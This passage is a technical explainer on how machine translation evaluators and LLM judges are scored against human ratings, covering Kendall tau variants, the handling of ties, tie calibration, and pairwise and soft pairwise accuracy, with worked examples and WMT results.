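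Whether m2 is worse depends on what the zeros mean and how the evaluator will be used. If the zeros are MQM scores for error-free translations, m2's ordering of them is probably spurious. If they are the bottom of a coarse rating scale, m2's ordering may be right, and the older WMT rule of ignoring such pairs is reasonable. m2 is the better evaluator for someone who wants only the best of the six outputs, because it ranks output 6 first, while m1's only mistake is in choosing the top output.

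### What rounding does to each variant

The WMT variants differ in how they treat pairs tied only for the evaluator, and the example has none. Suppose the human scores have no ties, and an evaluator with long decimal scores orders 70% of pairs correctly and 30% incorrectly. With no ties, every variant equals 0.40. Rounding the evaluator's scores then turns 40% of all pairs into ties. These pairs had close scores, and the evaluator had ordered them correctly only slightly more often than incorrectly (22% of all pairs against 18%). That leaves 48% of pairs concordant, 12% discordant and 40% tied. The table omits τ_c because its value after rounding also depends on n and k.

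| Variant | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| τ_13 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| τ_b | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| τ_a and τ_14 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| τ_10 | 0.40 | −0.04 |

Rounding can only remove information, and here it removed a little that was useful, so a slight fall seems about right. τ_b rises because the first bracket in its denominator shrinks when the evaluator separates fewer pairs. Differentiating τ_b shows that a small batch of new ties raises it if the evaluator's share correct minus its share incorrect on those pairs is less than half its average. This evaluator is right 70% of the time, so tying a few pairs on which it is right less than about 60% of the time raises τ_b, even if it does better than chance on them.

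The real data contain a case almost this stark. MaTESe is a neural evaluator that marks errors in a translation and adds up penalties for their severity, so its scores take few different values. On the pooled English–Russian data from WMT 2022, Deutsch and colleagues report these results for MaTESe and for Metric-X, which outputs decimals and almost never ties, with ranks among 17 evaluators:

| Variant | MaTESe | Metric-X |
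|---|---|---|
| τ_13 | 0.529 (1st) | 0.477 (4th) |
| τ_b | 0.279 (12th) | 0.420 (1st) |
| τ_14 | 0.165 (13th) | 0.477 (1st) |
| τ_10 | −0.523 (15th) | 0.477 (1st) |

Dividing τ_14 by τ_13 gives (C + D)/(C + D + T_m), which is the fraction of pairs that the metric ordered, among those the human did not tie. This is 0.31 for MaTESe, which ordered about 24% of those pairs correctly and 7% incorrectly, and tied 69%. Metric-X ordered about 74% correctly and 26% incorrectly. τ_13 depends only on how often a metric is right about the pairs it orders, and by that measure MaTESe did slightly better than Metric-X (76% against 74%). But MaTESe ordered fewer than a third of the pairs, and those may well have been the easier ones.

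Ties therefore don't always count against an evaluator. Kocmi and Federmann found that GPT-4, prompted for a score from 0 to 100 without a reference translation, answered 95 for 60.6% of translations. At that rate, two translations picked at random would both get 95 about 37% of the time. The prompt did very well at comparing whole systems but less well on single translations, and they suggested that Kendall's penalty for ties might partly explain the weaker result. However, they used τ_b, under which ties can raise a score as well as lower it, so their explanation is less certain than it would be for τ_10.

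### Breaking ties at random

Under τ_10, an evaluator can never gain by predicting a tie. The statistic ignores pairs that the human tied and counts a predicted tie on any other pair as an error. An evaluator that gives every output the same score gets −1, the same as one that reverses every human ordering, while one that assigns random numbers gets about 0.

This makes τ_10 easy to exploit. Take each pair that the evaluator tied but the human separated, and flip a coin to decide the order. Half of these pairs become concordant on average, and the other half remain errors, as they already were. The expected result is

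(C + T_m/2 − D − T_m/2) / (C + D + T_m) = (C − D) / (C + D + T_m)

which is τ_14. The expected gain is the share of human-separated pairs that the evaluator had tied.

Deutsch and colleagues tried this on the English–German data from WMT 2022, comparing translations of the same sentence. Random tie-breaking raised MaTESe's τ_10 from −0.459 to about 0.15, and raised that of GEMBA-GPT-3.5, the GPT-3.5 version of GEMBA, from −0.344 to about the same level. COMET-22, which rarely ties, gained only about 0.005. MaTESe's τ_14 on these data is 0.171, roughly what the formula predicts. Random tie-breaking adds no information about translation quality, so MaTESe's gain of about 0.6 shows how much the rule about ties had lowered its score. MaTESe ranked more pairs correctly than incorrectly and gave most pairs tied scores, although the original −0.459 suggests that it usually prefers the worse translation.

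### Items that drop out of the average

τ_b has a different weakness when researchers calculate it for each item and then average. Suppose an evaluator gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Then C, D and T_h are all zero, the first bracket of the denominator is zero, and τ_b is 0/0, which is undefined. Software returns "not a number" (NaN), and in practice researchers leave that item out of the average. The same thing happens if the human scores are all equal, but then the item drops out for every evaluator. When the evaluator's scores are equal, it drops out for that evaluator alone.

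A small example shows the effect. Two source sentences have four translations each, listed from best to worst according to the human, who gives no ties:

| Sentence | Evaluator's scores | τ_b | Scores after rounding | τ_b after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.81, 0.83, 0.82, 0.84 | −0.67 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | undefined |
| Average | | 0.17 | | 1 |

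Rounding the scores to one decimal place makes the evaluator look perfect instead of nearly useless, because the sentence it got wrong becomes a tie and is no longer counted. Hard sentences are the most likely to be dropped this way, since translations of similar quality usually get similar scores, which rounding makes equal.

Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into equal-width buckets. With few buckets, many items dropped out and the average τ_b rose sharply. A team could have used this to climb the 2022 ranking, because WMT didn't account for how many items remained. Deutsch and colleagues don't suggest that anyone did, but evaluators with naturally coarse scores benefited anyway. On English–German, MaTESe had a τ_b of 0.281 and appeared to beat Metric-X, at 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored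 0.296 and the order reversed. Metric-X must have averaged about 0.21 on the 360 sentences that MaTESe's average left out, so those sentences were harder.

Grouping by item makes such gaps likely because each item has only about 15 translations, but they also occur in longer lists. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) correlated GPT-4's scores with human scores separately for each summarization system, using 100 summaries per system. GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system 5 out of 5 for factual consistency, so the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations for that system are all undefined. Pearson and Spearman both divide by the spread of the evaluator's scores, which is zero in this case.

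Counting an undefined item as 0 would keep it in the average but penalize an evaluator for giving equal scores to translations the human also scored as equal or nearly equal. It is simpler to compare evaluators only on items where all of them have a defined value. This makes the comparison fair, but one very coarse evaluator could then remove many hard items for everyone. τ_a is always defined because its denominator is never zero.

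### Whole-number and weighted scores in G-Eval

Ties also explain an odd result from the early days of language-model judges. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 grade summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They noticed that the models nearly always answered in whole numbers, even when asked for decimals, and that on some tasks one score dominated. So they weighted each possible score by the probability that the model would give it:

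score = Σ p(s) × s

For example, a model that would answer 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4 gives the summary a score of 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability.

They compared the two kinds of score with human ratings on SummEval, calculating the correlation for each article's summaries. These are the results for GPT-4:

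| Quality | Spearman, weighted | Spearman, whole numbers | Kendall, weighted | Kendall, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.457 | 0.472 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.425 | 0.459 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.455 | 0.473 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.511 | 0.433 | 0.444 |
| Average as printed | 0.514 | 0.502 | 0.418 | 0.446 |

Weighted scores have the higher Spearman correlation for all four qualities, and whole-number scores have the higher Kendall correlation for all four. The published averages don't match the rows above them, because the fluency figures changed between Liu and colleagues' preprint and the published paper but the averages didn't. Recalculated from the published rows, the Spearman averages are 0.536 for weighted scores and 0.519 for whole numbers, and the Kendall averages are 0.443 and 0.462, so the reversal remains. Some of the Spearman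 gaps are tiny, and the one for fluency is 0.001. With GPT-3.5, weighting improved both coefficients on average, and only consistency showed the reversal.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high Kendall's tau for whole-number scores to ties. They argue that tied pairs, which are neither concordant nor discordant, can raise tau without reflecting any real ability, so they warn against comparing these figures with those of other evaluators. The paper doesn't name the variant of tau, but the argument works for τ_b, SciPy's default, whose denominator shrinks when there are ties, and not for τ_a, whose denominator counts every pair.

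A rough calculation supports them. Suppose rounding sorts the outputs into five equally common scores, so that a fifth of all pairs become ties. The denominator of τ_b shrinks by a factor of √0.8, or about 11%. Spearman's denominator depends on the spread of the ranks, which falls by only about 2%, because outputs that become tied already had similar ranks. If rounding also lost enough information to lower both numerators by 5%, τ_b would rise by about 6% and Spearman would fall by about 3%. GPT-4's printed averages rose by 7% on τ_b and fell by 2% on Spearman. Its scores were surely not spread evenly, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a small loss of information can look like an improvement on Kendall.

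GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these correlations are weak evidence about current judges, but both practices are still in use. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behavior in language models, uses probability-weighted scores from GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses judge scores from 1 to 5 on SummEval and, citing the G-Eval paper, reports Spearman and Kendall correlations for each article's summaries.

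## Pairwise accuracy that counts ties

Deutsch and colleagues responded to the problems with τ by proposing that researchers simply count correct pairs. Their statistic, tie-aware pairwise accuracy (acc_eq), is the share of all pairs that the evaluator either puts in the human's order or correctly ties:

acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

For the six outputs in the previous section, m1 scores (8 + 6)/15 = 0.93 and m2 scores (9 + 0)/15 = 0.60.

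An exact copy of the human scores gets an acc_eq of 1, which τ_a couldn't guarantee. The value is always defined, so hard items can't drop out of the average as they do with τ_b. Deutsch and colleagues also define τ_eq, a version on the scale of τ that subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones. It equals 2 × acc_eq − 1, so it ranks evaluators identically. They prefer the accuracy because it is easier to read. A value of 0.6 means the evaluator got 60% of the pairs right.

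The formula unfairly penalizes evaluators that output long decimals, because they rarely give two translations the same score. Humans tied 53% of the same-sentence pairs in the 2022 English–German data, so an evaluator that never produces ties can't score above 0.47 there, even if it orders every other pair correctly. Metric-X scored 0.325 and came 11th of 18, while the dummy evaluator that gives every translation the same score got 0.534 and came fourth.

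### Tie calibration

To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues treat small differences in an evaluator's scores as ties. Their procedure, tie calibration, chooses a threshold ε (epsilon) for each evaluator and counts two outputs as tied if their scores differ by at most ε.

The search starts at ε = 0 by counting the five kinds of pair. It then sorts all the pairs by the difference between the evaluator's two scores and goes through them from smallest to largest. Each pair it reaches becomes a tie, which is correct (T_hm) if the human also tied the pair and wrong (T_m) otherwise. The search recalculates acc_eq at each new difference and keeps the threshold that gave the highest value. It doesn't have to check other thresholds, because acc_eq changes only when ε reaches the difference for some pair.

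Suppose five translations, a to e, have human scores of 0, 0, 0, −1 and −5, and an evaluator gives them 96, 92, 90, 89 and 70. The evaluator correctly orders all seven pairs that the human scored differently, but it also gives different scores to the three pairs that the human tied, so its accuracy starts at 7 out of 10.

| Threshold ε | Pair that becomes a tie | Human's view of the pair | Correct pairs out of 10 |
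|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 7 |
| 1 | c and d | c better | 6 |
| 2 | b and c | equal | 7 |
| 3 | b and d | b better | 6 |
| 4 | a and b | equal | 7 |
| 6 | a and c | equal | 8 |
| 7 | a and d | a better | 7 |
| 19 to 26 | e with each of the others | e worse | 6, 5, 4, 3 |

The best threshold is 6, where acc_eq is 0.8. It gains three correct ties but loses two correct orderings. It also ties a with c and c with d, but still ranks a above d. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that calibrated ties needn't produce a consistent ranking, and compare this to significance tests between pairs, which can be inconsistent in the same way. They also acknowledge assuming that a given difference in score means the same thing anywhere on the evaluator's scale. Their results changed little when they used relative differences instead.

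Calibration doesn't rescue a bad match. Applied to the earlier example, it raises m2 from 0.60 to 0.67 and leaves m1 at 0.93.

Sorting the pairs is the slowest step, taking time proportional to n² log n for n outputs. When scores are grouped by item, the procedure uses one threshold for the whole dataset but compares only translations of the same sentence, which keeps the number of pairs manageable. Pooled data can have hundreds of millions of pairs, so Deutsch and colleagues search a random sample. In 30 trials with samples as small as 10% of the pairs, the resulting accuracy was never off by more than 0.00005.

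### How the 2022 ranking changed

The choice of statistic drastically rearranges the WMT 2022 evaluators. These are Deutsch and colleagues' results for English–German, grouped by item, with ranks among 18 evaluators including the dummy:

| Evaluator | Pairs tied | τ_b | τ_10 | acc_eq, uncalibrated | acc_eq, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.567 (3rd) | 0.573 (6th) |
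| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (1st) | 0.582 (4th) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.325 (11th) | 0.605 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5th) | 0.366 (2nd) | 0.325 (12th) | 0.594 (3rd) |
| Same score for everything | 100% | 0 (17th) | −1 (18th) | 0.534 (4th) | 0.534 (18th) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first under τ_b, near the bottom under τ_10, and in between under calibrated acc_eq. For English–Russian, it similarly ranks first under τ_b, 13th under τ_10 and sixth under calibrated acc_eq, while Metric-X ranks second, first and first.

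The published tie rates, accuracies and τ_a values make it possible to work out roughly how each evaluator handled the English–German pairs before calibration:

| Share of all pairs | GEMBA-GPT-4 | MaTESe | Metric-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order (C) | 15% | 14% | 32% |
| Wrong order (D) | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Correct tie (T_hm) | 42% | 45% | 1% |
| Tied only for the evaluator (T_m) | 28% | 27% | 0% |
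| Tied only for the human (T_h) | 11% | 9% | 53% |

GEMBA-GPT-4 scores poorly under τ_10 because the 28% of pairs that it tied but humans did not count as errors, while the 42% that it tied correctly earn no credit. τ_b penalizes such ties much less. Calculated from these shares, τ_b is about 0.28 for GEMBA-GPT-4, 0.26 for Metric-X and 0.22 for MaTESe. This suggests that MaTESe ranked second because of the items that dropped out of its average, which fits Metric-X's lead over it when both are scored on the same sentences. GEMBA-GPT-4's lead over Metric-X doesn't depend on missing items in the same way.

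Almost all the gains from calibration go to evaluators with decimal scores. A threshold of 0.04 raises Metric-X's pairwise accuracy by 0.28. GEMBA-GPT-4 gains only 0.006 from a threshold of 4 points, and MaTESe gains nothing because its best threshold is zero.

All four evaluators are from 2022 or 2023, so their ranks are of little help in choosing an evaluator now. The mechanism still applies, because it depends only on whether an evaluator gives scores in round numbers, as many judges do, or in decimals, as neural metrics and reward models do.

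### Whether human ties deserve credit

The argument for calibrated acc_eq assumes that two translations with equal MQM scores are usually equally good, since a professional looked for errors in both and in most cases found none. If so, a statistic should give more credit to an evaluator that judges them equal than to one that ranks them. The argument also assumes that an evaluator with decimal scores can judge two translations equal by giving them nearly the same score. A fair comparison must then count small score differences as ties.

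Whether equal scores mean equal quality depends on the data. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) lists the share of tied pairs in each year's MQM scores. For English–German it was 15% in 2020, 45% in 2021, 53% in 2022 and 23% in 2023. Translation quality can't have changed that much from year to year. In 2023 the English–German segments were whole paragraphs, which leave more room for errors, so two translations were less likely to both be error-free. The 2020 translations had three annotations each, and averaging several people's scores breaks many ties. The share of human ties therefore depends partly on how long the segments are and how many people score them.

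Ties between two error-free translations are more convincing than ties between equal penalties for different errors, and they made up most of the human ties in the 2022 English–German data. To check whether the scoring formula mattered, Deutsch and colleagues repeated their English–Russian analysis with penalties divided by the length of the translation. Dividing by length can't separate two error-free translations, and ties fell only from 44% to 37%. τ_b still favored evaluators with many ties, and τ_10 still penalized them.

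The argument for counting ties is weaker for ratings from 1 to 5, where Gao and colleagues warn that ties are less trustworthy. Giving an evaluator credit for matching those ties may only reward it for copying the limits of the scale.

Treating small differences in an evaluator's scores as ties has better support. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) measured how well evaluators rank translations of the same source in the 2023 English–German data. COMET's average Spearman correlation with MQM scores was 0.46 over all translations but only 0.20 when none had a major error. For GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, the figures were 0.46 and 0.37. Some of the drop is unavoidable because good translations have similar or tied human scores, but COMET's larger drop suggests that much of its ranking of good translations is noise.

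Evaluators also rarely express "no errors" the way people do. Agrawal and colleagues rescaled scores to a common range and found that nine of 15 evaluators didn't give error-free translations a score of 0.99 or more. A threshold can still help such evaluators match human ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that Metric-X's new ties in the 2022 Chinese–English data were mostly among highly scored translations, so the threshold was working largely as a test for whether both translations looked perfect. They suggest making this explicit by fitting one threshold for perfect translations and another for the rest.

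### The score for always tying

An evaluator that ties every pair of translations gives no information about their quality, yet it scores 0.534 on English–German. After calibration it ranks last, but 0.534 also becomes the minimum score for every other evaluator, because any of them can reach it with a threshold large enough to tie every pair. REUSE, which slightly preferred the worse of two translations, rose from 0.319 to 0.534 in this way.

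A calibrated accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the share of human ties. Metric-X's 0.605 is only 15% of the way from the score for always predicting a tie to a perfect score, and GEMBA-GPT-4's 0.573 is 8% of the way. The problem gets worse as translations improve and human ties become more common. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, DiIanni and Deutsch report that all 26 evaluators scored between 0.680 and 0.689. The lowest score equals the share of human ties, so the best evaluator got less than one more pair in a hundred right than always predicting a tie would.

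Deutsch and colleagues offer a partial remedy by reporting ties and orderings separately. For ties, precision is T_hm/(T_hm + T_m), the share of the evaluator's ties that are also human ties, and recall is T_hm/(T_hm + T_h), the share of human ties that the evaluator finds. For orderings, precision is C/(C + D + T_h) and recall is C/(C + D + T_m). By the estimates above, GEMBA-GPT-4's ties had a precision of about 60%, compared with 53% for ties assigned at random, so most of its credit for ties came from the high frequency of human ties.

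At almost every threshold, COMET-22 was also much better at predicting ties than at ordering the pairs that humans did not rate as tied. A team choosing between two answers may care mostly about the ordering. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that such users set the threshold to get the balance they want between accuracy on ties and accuracy on ordering.

### Fitting the threshold to the test data

Tie calibration chooses each evaluator's threshold on the same human scores that it then uses to rank the evaluators. Most of machine learning would count that as cheating, so Deutsch and colleagues tested thresholds taken from a different year's data. They fitted a threshold for BLEURT-20, another neural metric, on the 2021 data and another on the 2022 data, then applied each to the other year. On English–German, the thresholds differed by 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed the accuracy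 by about 2% in relative terms. On Chinese–English, the 2021 threshold was close to zero and transferred badly. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the cause was the difference in the share of human ties, which they put at 23% in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Perrella and colleagues count 30% for 2021, which would still leave a large gap.

Deutsch and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair even if thresholds don't transfer, because every evaluator gets the best threshold for the same data. They cite a precedent from speech translation, where researchers have used an ideal division into sentences to score the translations.

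Perrella and colleagues dispute this reply. They argue that evaluators with continuous scores, which can take any value in a range, can adapt to the share of human ties far more closely than evaluators with a few distinct scores. They tested this by adding random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. Since the noise adds no information, a fair statistic should rank the noisy copies no higher than the originals.

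They then removed tied or untied pairs at random from the 2023 Chinese–English data to create test sets with 0% to 68% human ties. When ties were rare, the noisy copies beat the originals by a wide margin. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would rank second and the original second to last. The originals' best threshold stayed at zero until human ties reached 39%, while the continuous evaluators' thresholds kept changing.

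Let p be the share of an evaluator's ties that are also ties for the human. Leaving all of the evaluator's ties in place gets a fraction p of those pairs right. Breaking them at random gets (1 − p)/2 right, because half of the pairs that the human separated will come out in the correct order. The second number is larger when p is below one third, so adding noise can then raise accuracy. The original evaluator's ties stay tied at any threshold. The noisy copy can get roughly the better of the two results, because a zero threshold leaves its ties broken and a slightly larger one restores them.

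This limits the criticism's scope. About 60% of GEMBA-GPT-4's ties on the 2022 English–German data matched human ties, so adding noise would not have improved its rank there. An evaluator with coarse scores is more likely to be disadvantaged on data with few human ties, such as the 2023 Chinese–English set, where the rate is 24%. Perrella and colleagues also warn that the noisy copies lose their advantage at high tie rates because of how they were built, and that this doesn't prove the comparison is fair. An evaluator whose decimals are informative could still benefit from finer thresholds. Stefano Perrella also led the team that built MaTESe, one of the evaluators that gains nothing from calibration, but anyone can repeat the noise test with another evaluator.

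Using separate data to fit the threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues fitted thresholds on 20% of the test set, varied the share of human ties in that 20%, and ranked the evaluators on the other 80%. The ranking was unstable, and evaluators with continuous scores ranked lower when the two sets had very different shares of ties. They still prefer separate data, because its tie rate won't exactly match that of the data used for ranking, but they make no firm recommendation. They find it most promising to work out what a given difference in an evaluator's scores means for quality and set the tie threshold in advance. Users would then also know when to ignore a difference.

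Human scores provide another test because they are coarse too. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, took one set of human scores as the standard and ranked other sets alongside automatic evaluators. They used the two statistics from WMT 2024, calibrated acc_eq and soft pairwise accuracy, which compares whole systems. On the 2023 English–German data, a set of Error Span Annotation scores ranked second under soft pairwise accuracy and 14th under acc_eq. On Chinese–English from the same year, a set of direct ratings fell from fourth to 22nd. Proietti and colleagues think one reason for these drops may be that calibrated acc_eq favors continuous scores.

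Calibration can't be the only cause of the gap. The two statistics measure different abilities, and averaging scores to compare systems smooths out much of the noise in a person's individual scores. The English–German comparison covered only 145 segments. Coarse scores also don't always do badly under acc_eq. In the 2022 English–German data, one additional set of MQM scores came first under both statistics, although another fell from first to sixth. The human results give reason to distrust small leads under calibrated acc_eq, but they don't show how much of the gap calibration causes.

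### Small and large differences

acc_eq gives a pair the same weight whether the human scores differ by a misplaced comma or by a translation that makes no sense. DiIanni and Deutsch, the second of whom also co-wrote the paper that introduced acc_eq, criticize the statistic on this ground. They built a set of artificial evaluators from the 2024 English–German annotations, each of which knew about every error that the annotators had marked in one category and nothing about any other.

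| What the artificial evaluator knows about | Errors | Average penalty | acc_eq | Rank among 23 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 0.646 | 1st |
| Unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.81 | 0.558 | 2nd |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 | 3rd |
| Omission | 187 | 4.10 | 0.450 | 10th |
| Translation too garbled to mark | 39 | 25 | 0.431 | 16th |

An evaluator that called every pair a tie would score 0.429 on these data. One that detects every garbled translation and nothing else barely improves on that, because there are so few of them. One that detects only punctuation errors scores 0.526, which would have put it level with the fourth-best of the 26 real evaluators on the same data. A real evaluator couldn't easily match this, because it would have to detect exactly the punctuation errors the annotators marked, but the result shows how much acc_eq rewards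 frequent, trivial distinctions. Across the error categories, acc_eq had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors and only 0.30 with their average penalty.

One defense of acc_eq is that it is meant to measure ordering. Researchers can report a Pearson correlation beside it, or DiIanni and Deutsch's Pairwise Difference Pearson. Another defense is that MQM penalties are set by convention, so a statistic that uses their size depends on the choice to count a major error as five times as bad as a minor one.

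The punctuation result also points to an asymmetry in tie calibration. The procedure treats small differences in the evaluator's scores as ties, but it treats any difference in the human scores as a preference. If two translations differ by a single comma, with a penalty of 0.1, an evaluator that calls them equal gets the pair wrong.

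## Pairwise accuracy between whole systems

Whole systems almost never tie, because their scores are averages over hundreds of outputs. Researchers can therefore count the pairs of systems that an evaluator puts in the same order as humans do, without needing a rule for ties. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this count for machine translation, and WMT used it to rank evaluators from 2021 to 2023.

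### Counting pairs of systems

For each pair of systems, take the difference between their average human scores and the difference between their evaluator scores. System-level pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two differences have the same sign:

accuracy = (pairs with matching signs) / (all pairs)

Without ties, this is Kendall's τ on another scale.

Kocmi and colleagues had an unusually large set of human scores, with 2.3 million sentence ratings covering 4,380 systems. Between 2018 and 2021, bilingual annotators at Microsoft compared two to four systems at a time, rating each system's translations of the same 500 or so sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The study paired only systems from the same comparison, which gave 3,344 pairs for the languages that every metric supported.

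In almost half of these pairs, the two systems' human ratings didn't differ significantly. An evaluator could get such pairs right or wrong by luck, so Kocmi and colleagues recalculated accuracy after removing them. The p-values below come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the human ratings, and the accuracies are percentages. Prism-src is a neural metric that doesn't use a reference translation.

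| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs, p below 0.05 | 1,176 pairs, p below 0.001 | 541 pairs, p from 0.001 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 90.6 |
| BLEURT | 80.0 | 93.8 | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 96.2 | 75.0 |
| TER | 75.6 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 73.9 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 74.3 |
| Prism-src | 73.4 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 77.4 |

Removing the pairs without a significant difference raised every metric's accuracy by 10 to 14 points but left the order of the 12 metrics unchanged. Kocmi and colleagues write that the order also stays the same when the easiest pairs are removed as well, but their figures support this only for the top six metrics. Prism-src, which ranks second to last on all pairs, beats chrF, TER and BLEU after both removals.

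The removed pairs still contain some information. Subtracting the results for the 1,717 significant pairs from the totals shows that COMET matched the human order on about 70% of the other 1,627 pairs, and BLEU on about 60%. Both figures would be close to 50% if the human order within those pairs were pure noise.

The same metrics rank differently by Pearson's r, which Kocmi and colleagues calculated between the human and metric score differences across all the pairs. BLEURT, fourth by accuracy, came eighth of 12. TER, which shared seventh place by accuracy, came last with a correlation of 0.32. Kocmi and colleagues argue against using these correlations because some metrics, BLEURT above all, have different score ranges for different language pairs, so no single straight line fits all the data. Accuracy avoids this problem by using only the sign of each difference. TER's low correlation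 may have more to do with a few extreme differences than with score ranges.

WMT previously calculated Pearson separately for each language pair. This removes the problem of scale but leaves the correlation sensitive to outlier systems. In the 2020 results, COMET's average correlation was 0.853, well below the 0.906 of ESIM, another neural metric. Kocmi and colleagues traced much of the gap to a single English–Chinese system that COMET's submission had failed to score properly. Without that language pair, COMET led by 0.908 to 0.902. Under pairwise accuracy, a badly scored system can affect only the pairs that include it, however extreme its score is.

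### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain accuracy gives a narrow lead the same weight as a wide one. People who compare two systems with an evaluator should also test whether the difference in scores is significant. When Kocmi and colleagues excluded pairs whose COMET scores didn't differ significantly, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1%.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, build significance into the statistic without discarding any pairs. Their soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is one minus the average gap between the human and evaluator p-values. For N systems,

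SPA = [2 / N(N − 1)] × Σ (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

where the sum runs over all pairs of systems. For a given pair, p_h is the p-value for the hypothesis that system i is better than system j according to the human scores, and p_m is the same for the evaluator's scores.

Each p-value comes from a paired permutation test. For every segment, the test randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores, then calculates the difference between the systems' new averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. A value near 0 means system i is clearly better, a value near 1 means system j is clearly better, and 0.5 means the scores don't show which is better. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 turns SPA back into plain accuracy.

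Suppose human scores clearly favor system 1 over system 2 but barely separate systems 3 and 4, and two imaginary evaluators score all four:

| | Human p | Evaluator A's p | Evaluator B's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 against system 2 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| System 3 against system 4 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Plain accuracy on these pairs | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Soft accuracy on these pairs | | 0.595 | 0.945 |

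Evaluator A agrees with the human order on both pairs, so its plain accuracy is perfect. But its scores hardly separate systems 1 and 2, so its soft accuracy on that pair is 1 − |0.02 − 0.40| = 0.62. They sharply separate systems 3 and 4, so its soft accuracy there is 1 − |0.45 − 0.02| = 0.57. Evaluator B puts system 4 very slightly ahead of system 3, while people put it very slightly behind. B's plain accuracy on that pair is zero, but its soft accuracy drops by only 0.1.

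Nobody knows the true ranking of evaluators, so Thompson and colleagues compared the two statistics indirectly, using six datasets from WMT 2022 and 2023. When they recalculated the rankings with fewer translation systems, SPA's rankings changed less than pairwise accuracy's in all six datasets. They also calculated confidence intervals for two leading metrics using fewer segments, and SPA's intervals were narrower.

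SPA also separates evaluators that plain accuracy can't. The 14 systems in the 2022 English–German data form 91 pairs, so plain accuracy can take only 92 values, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. Plain accuracy gave the 21 metrics only 11 different scores, one of which was shared by five metrics, while SPA gave each metric a different score. With SPA, 163 of the 210 comparisons between metrics were significant, against 108 with plain accuracy. Across the six datasets, SPA produced on average 31% more significant comparisons and 40% more rank groups than plain accuracy.

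All this makes SPA more precise, but it doesn't prove that SPA ranks the right evaluators first. When human scores don't separate two systems, as with systems 3 and 4, the systems may be equally good, or people may have rated too few segments. In the second case, an evaluator that detects a real difference loses credit for it.

This probably happens often, because evaluators' scores tend to reach significance at much smaller differences than human scores do. Lavie and colleagues estimated from the 2025 WMT data that when two systems' GPT-4.1 scores differ by 1.5 points, there is an 80% chance that the difference is significant. The GPT-4.1 gap has to be 6.1 points for an 80% chance that the human scores also differ significantly. For BLEU, the two gaps are 0.87 and 3.0 points. These estimates don't measure how many of the smaller differences are real.

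SPA also depends on the size of the test set. With enough segments, even a tiny real difference gives a p-value close to 0 or 1, and SPA approaches plain accuracy. Comparing SPA scores from test sets of very different sizes is therefore risky. The permutation test also treats a system's score as the average of its segment scores. BLEU and chrF aren't computed that way, so their SPA scores are based on approximations of these metrics.

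### Which pairs to count

The choice between plain and soft accuracy made little difference to evaluators' scores or order in the 2025 WMT results. Lavie and colleagues calculated both for 45 evaluators, averaging over 14 language pairs. No evaluator's two scores differed by more than 0.033, and only evaluators within 0.02 of each other under soft accuracy changed places. But soft accuracy sorted the evaluators into 20 rank groups, compared with 10 under plain accuracy.

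Changing which systems were compared had a larger effect. Some developers train translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, and those metrics may then overrate the systems' translations. Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA using only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. In the table, BERTScore matches words in the translation and reference by their neural representations, and Q_MQM is a Qwen 3 model prompted to evaluate translations.

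| Evaluator | SPA, all systems | Rank group | SPA, selected systems | Rank group |
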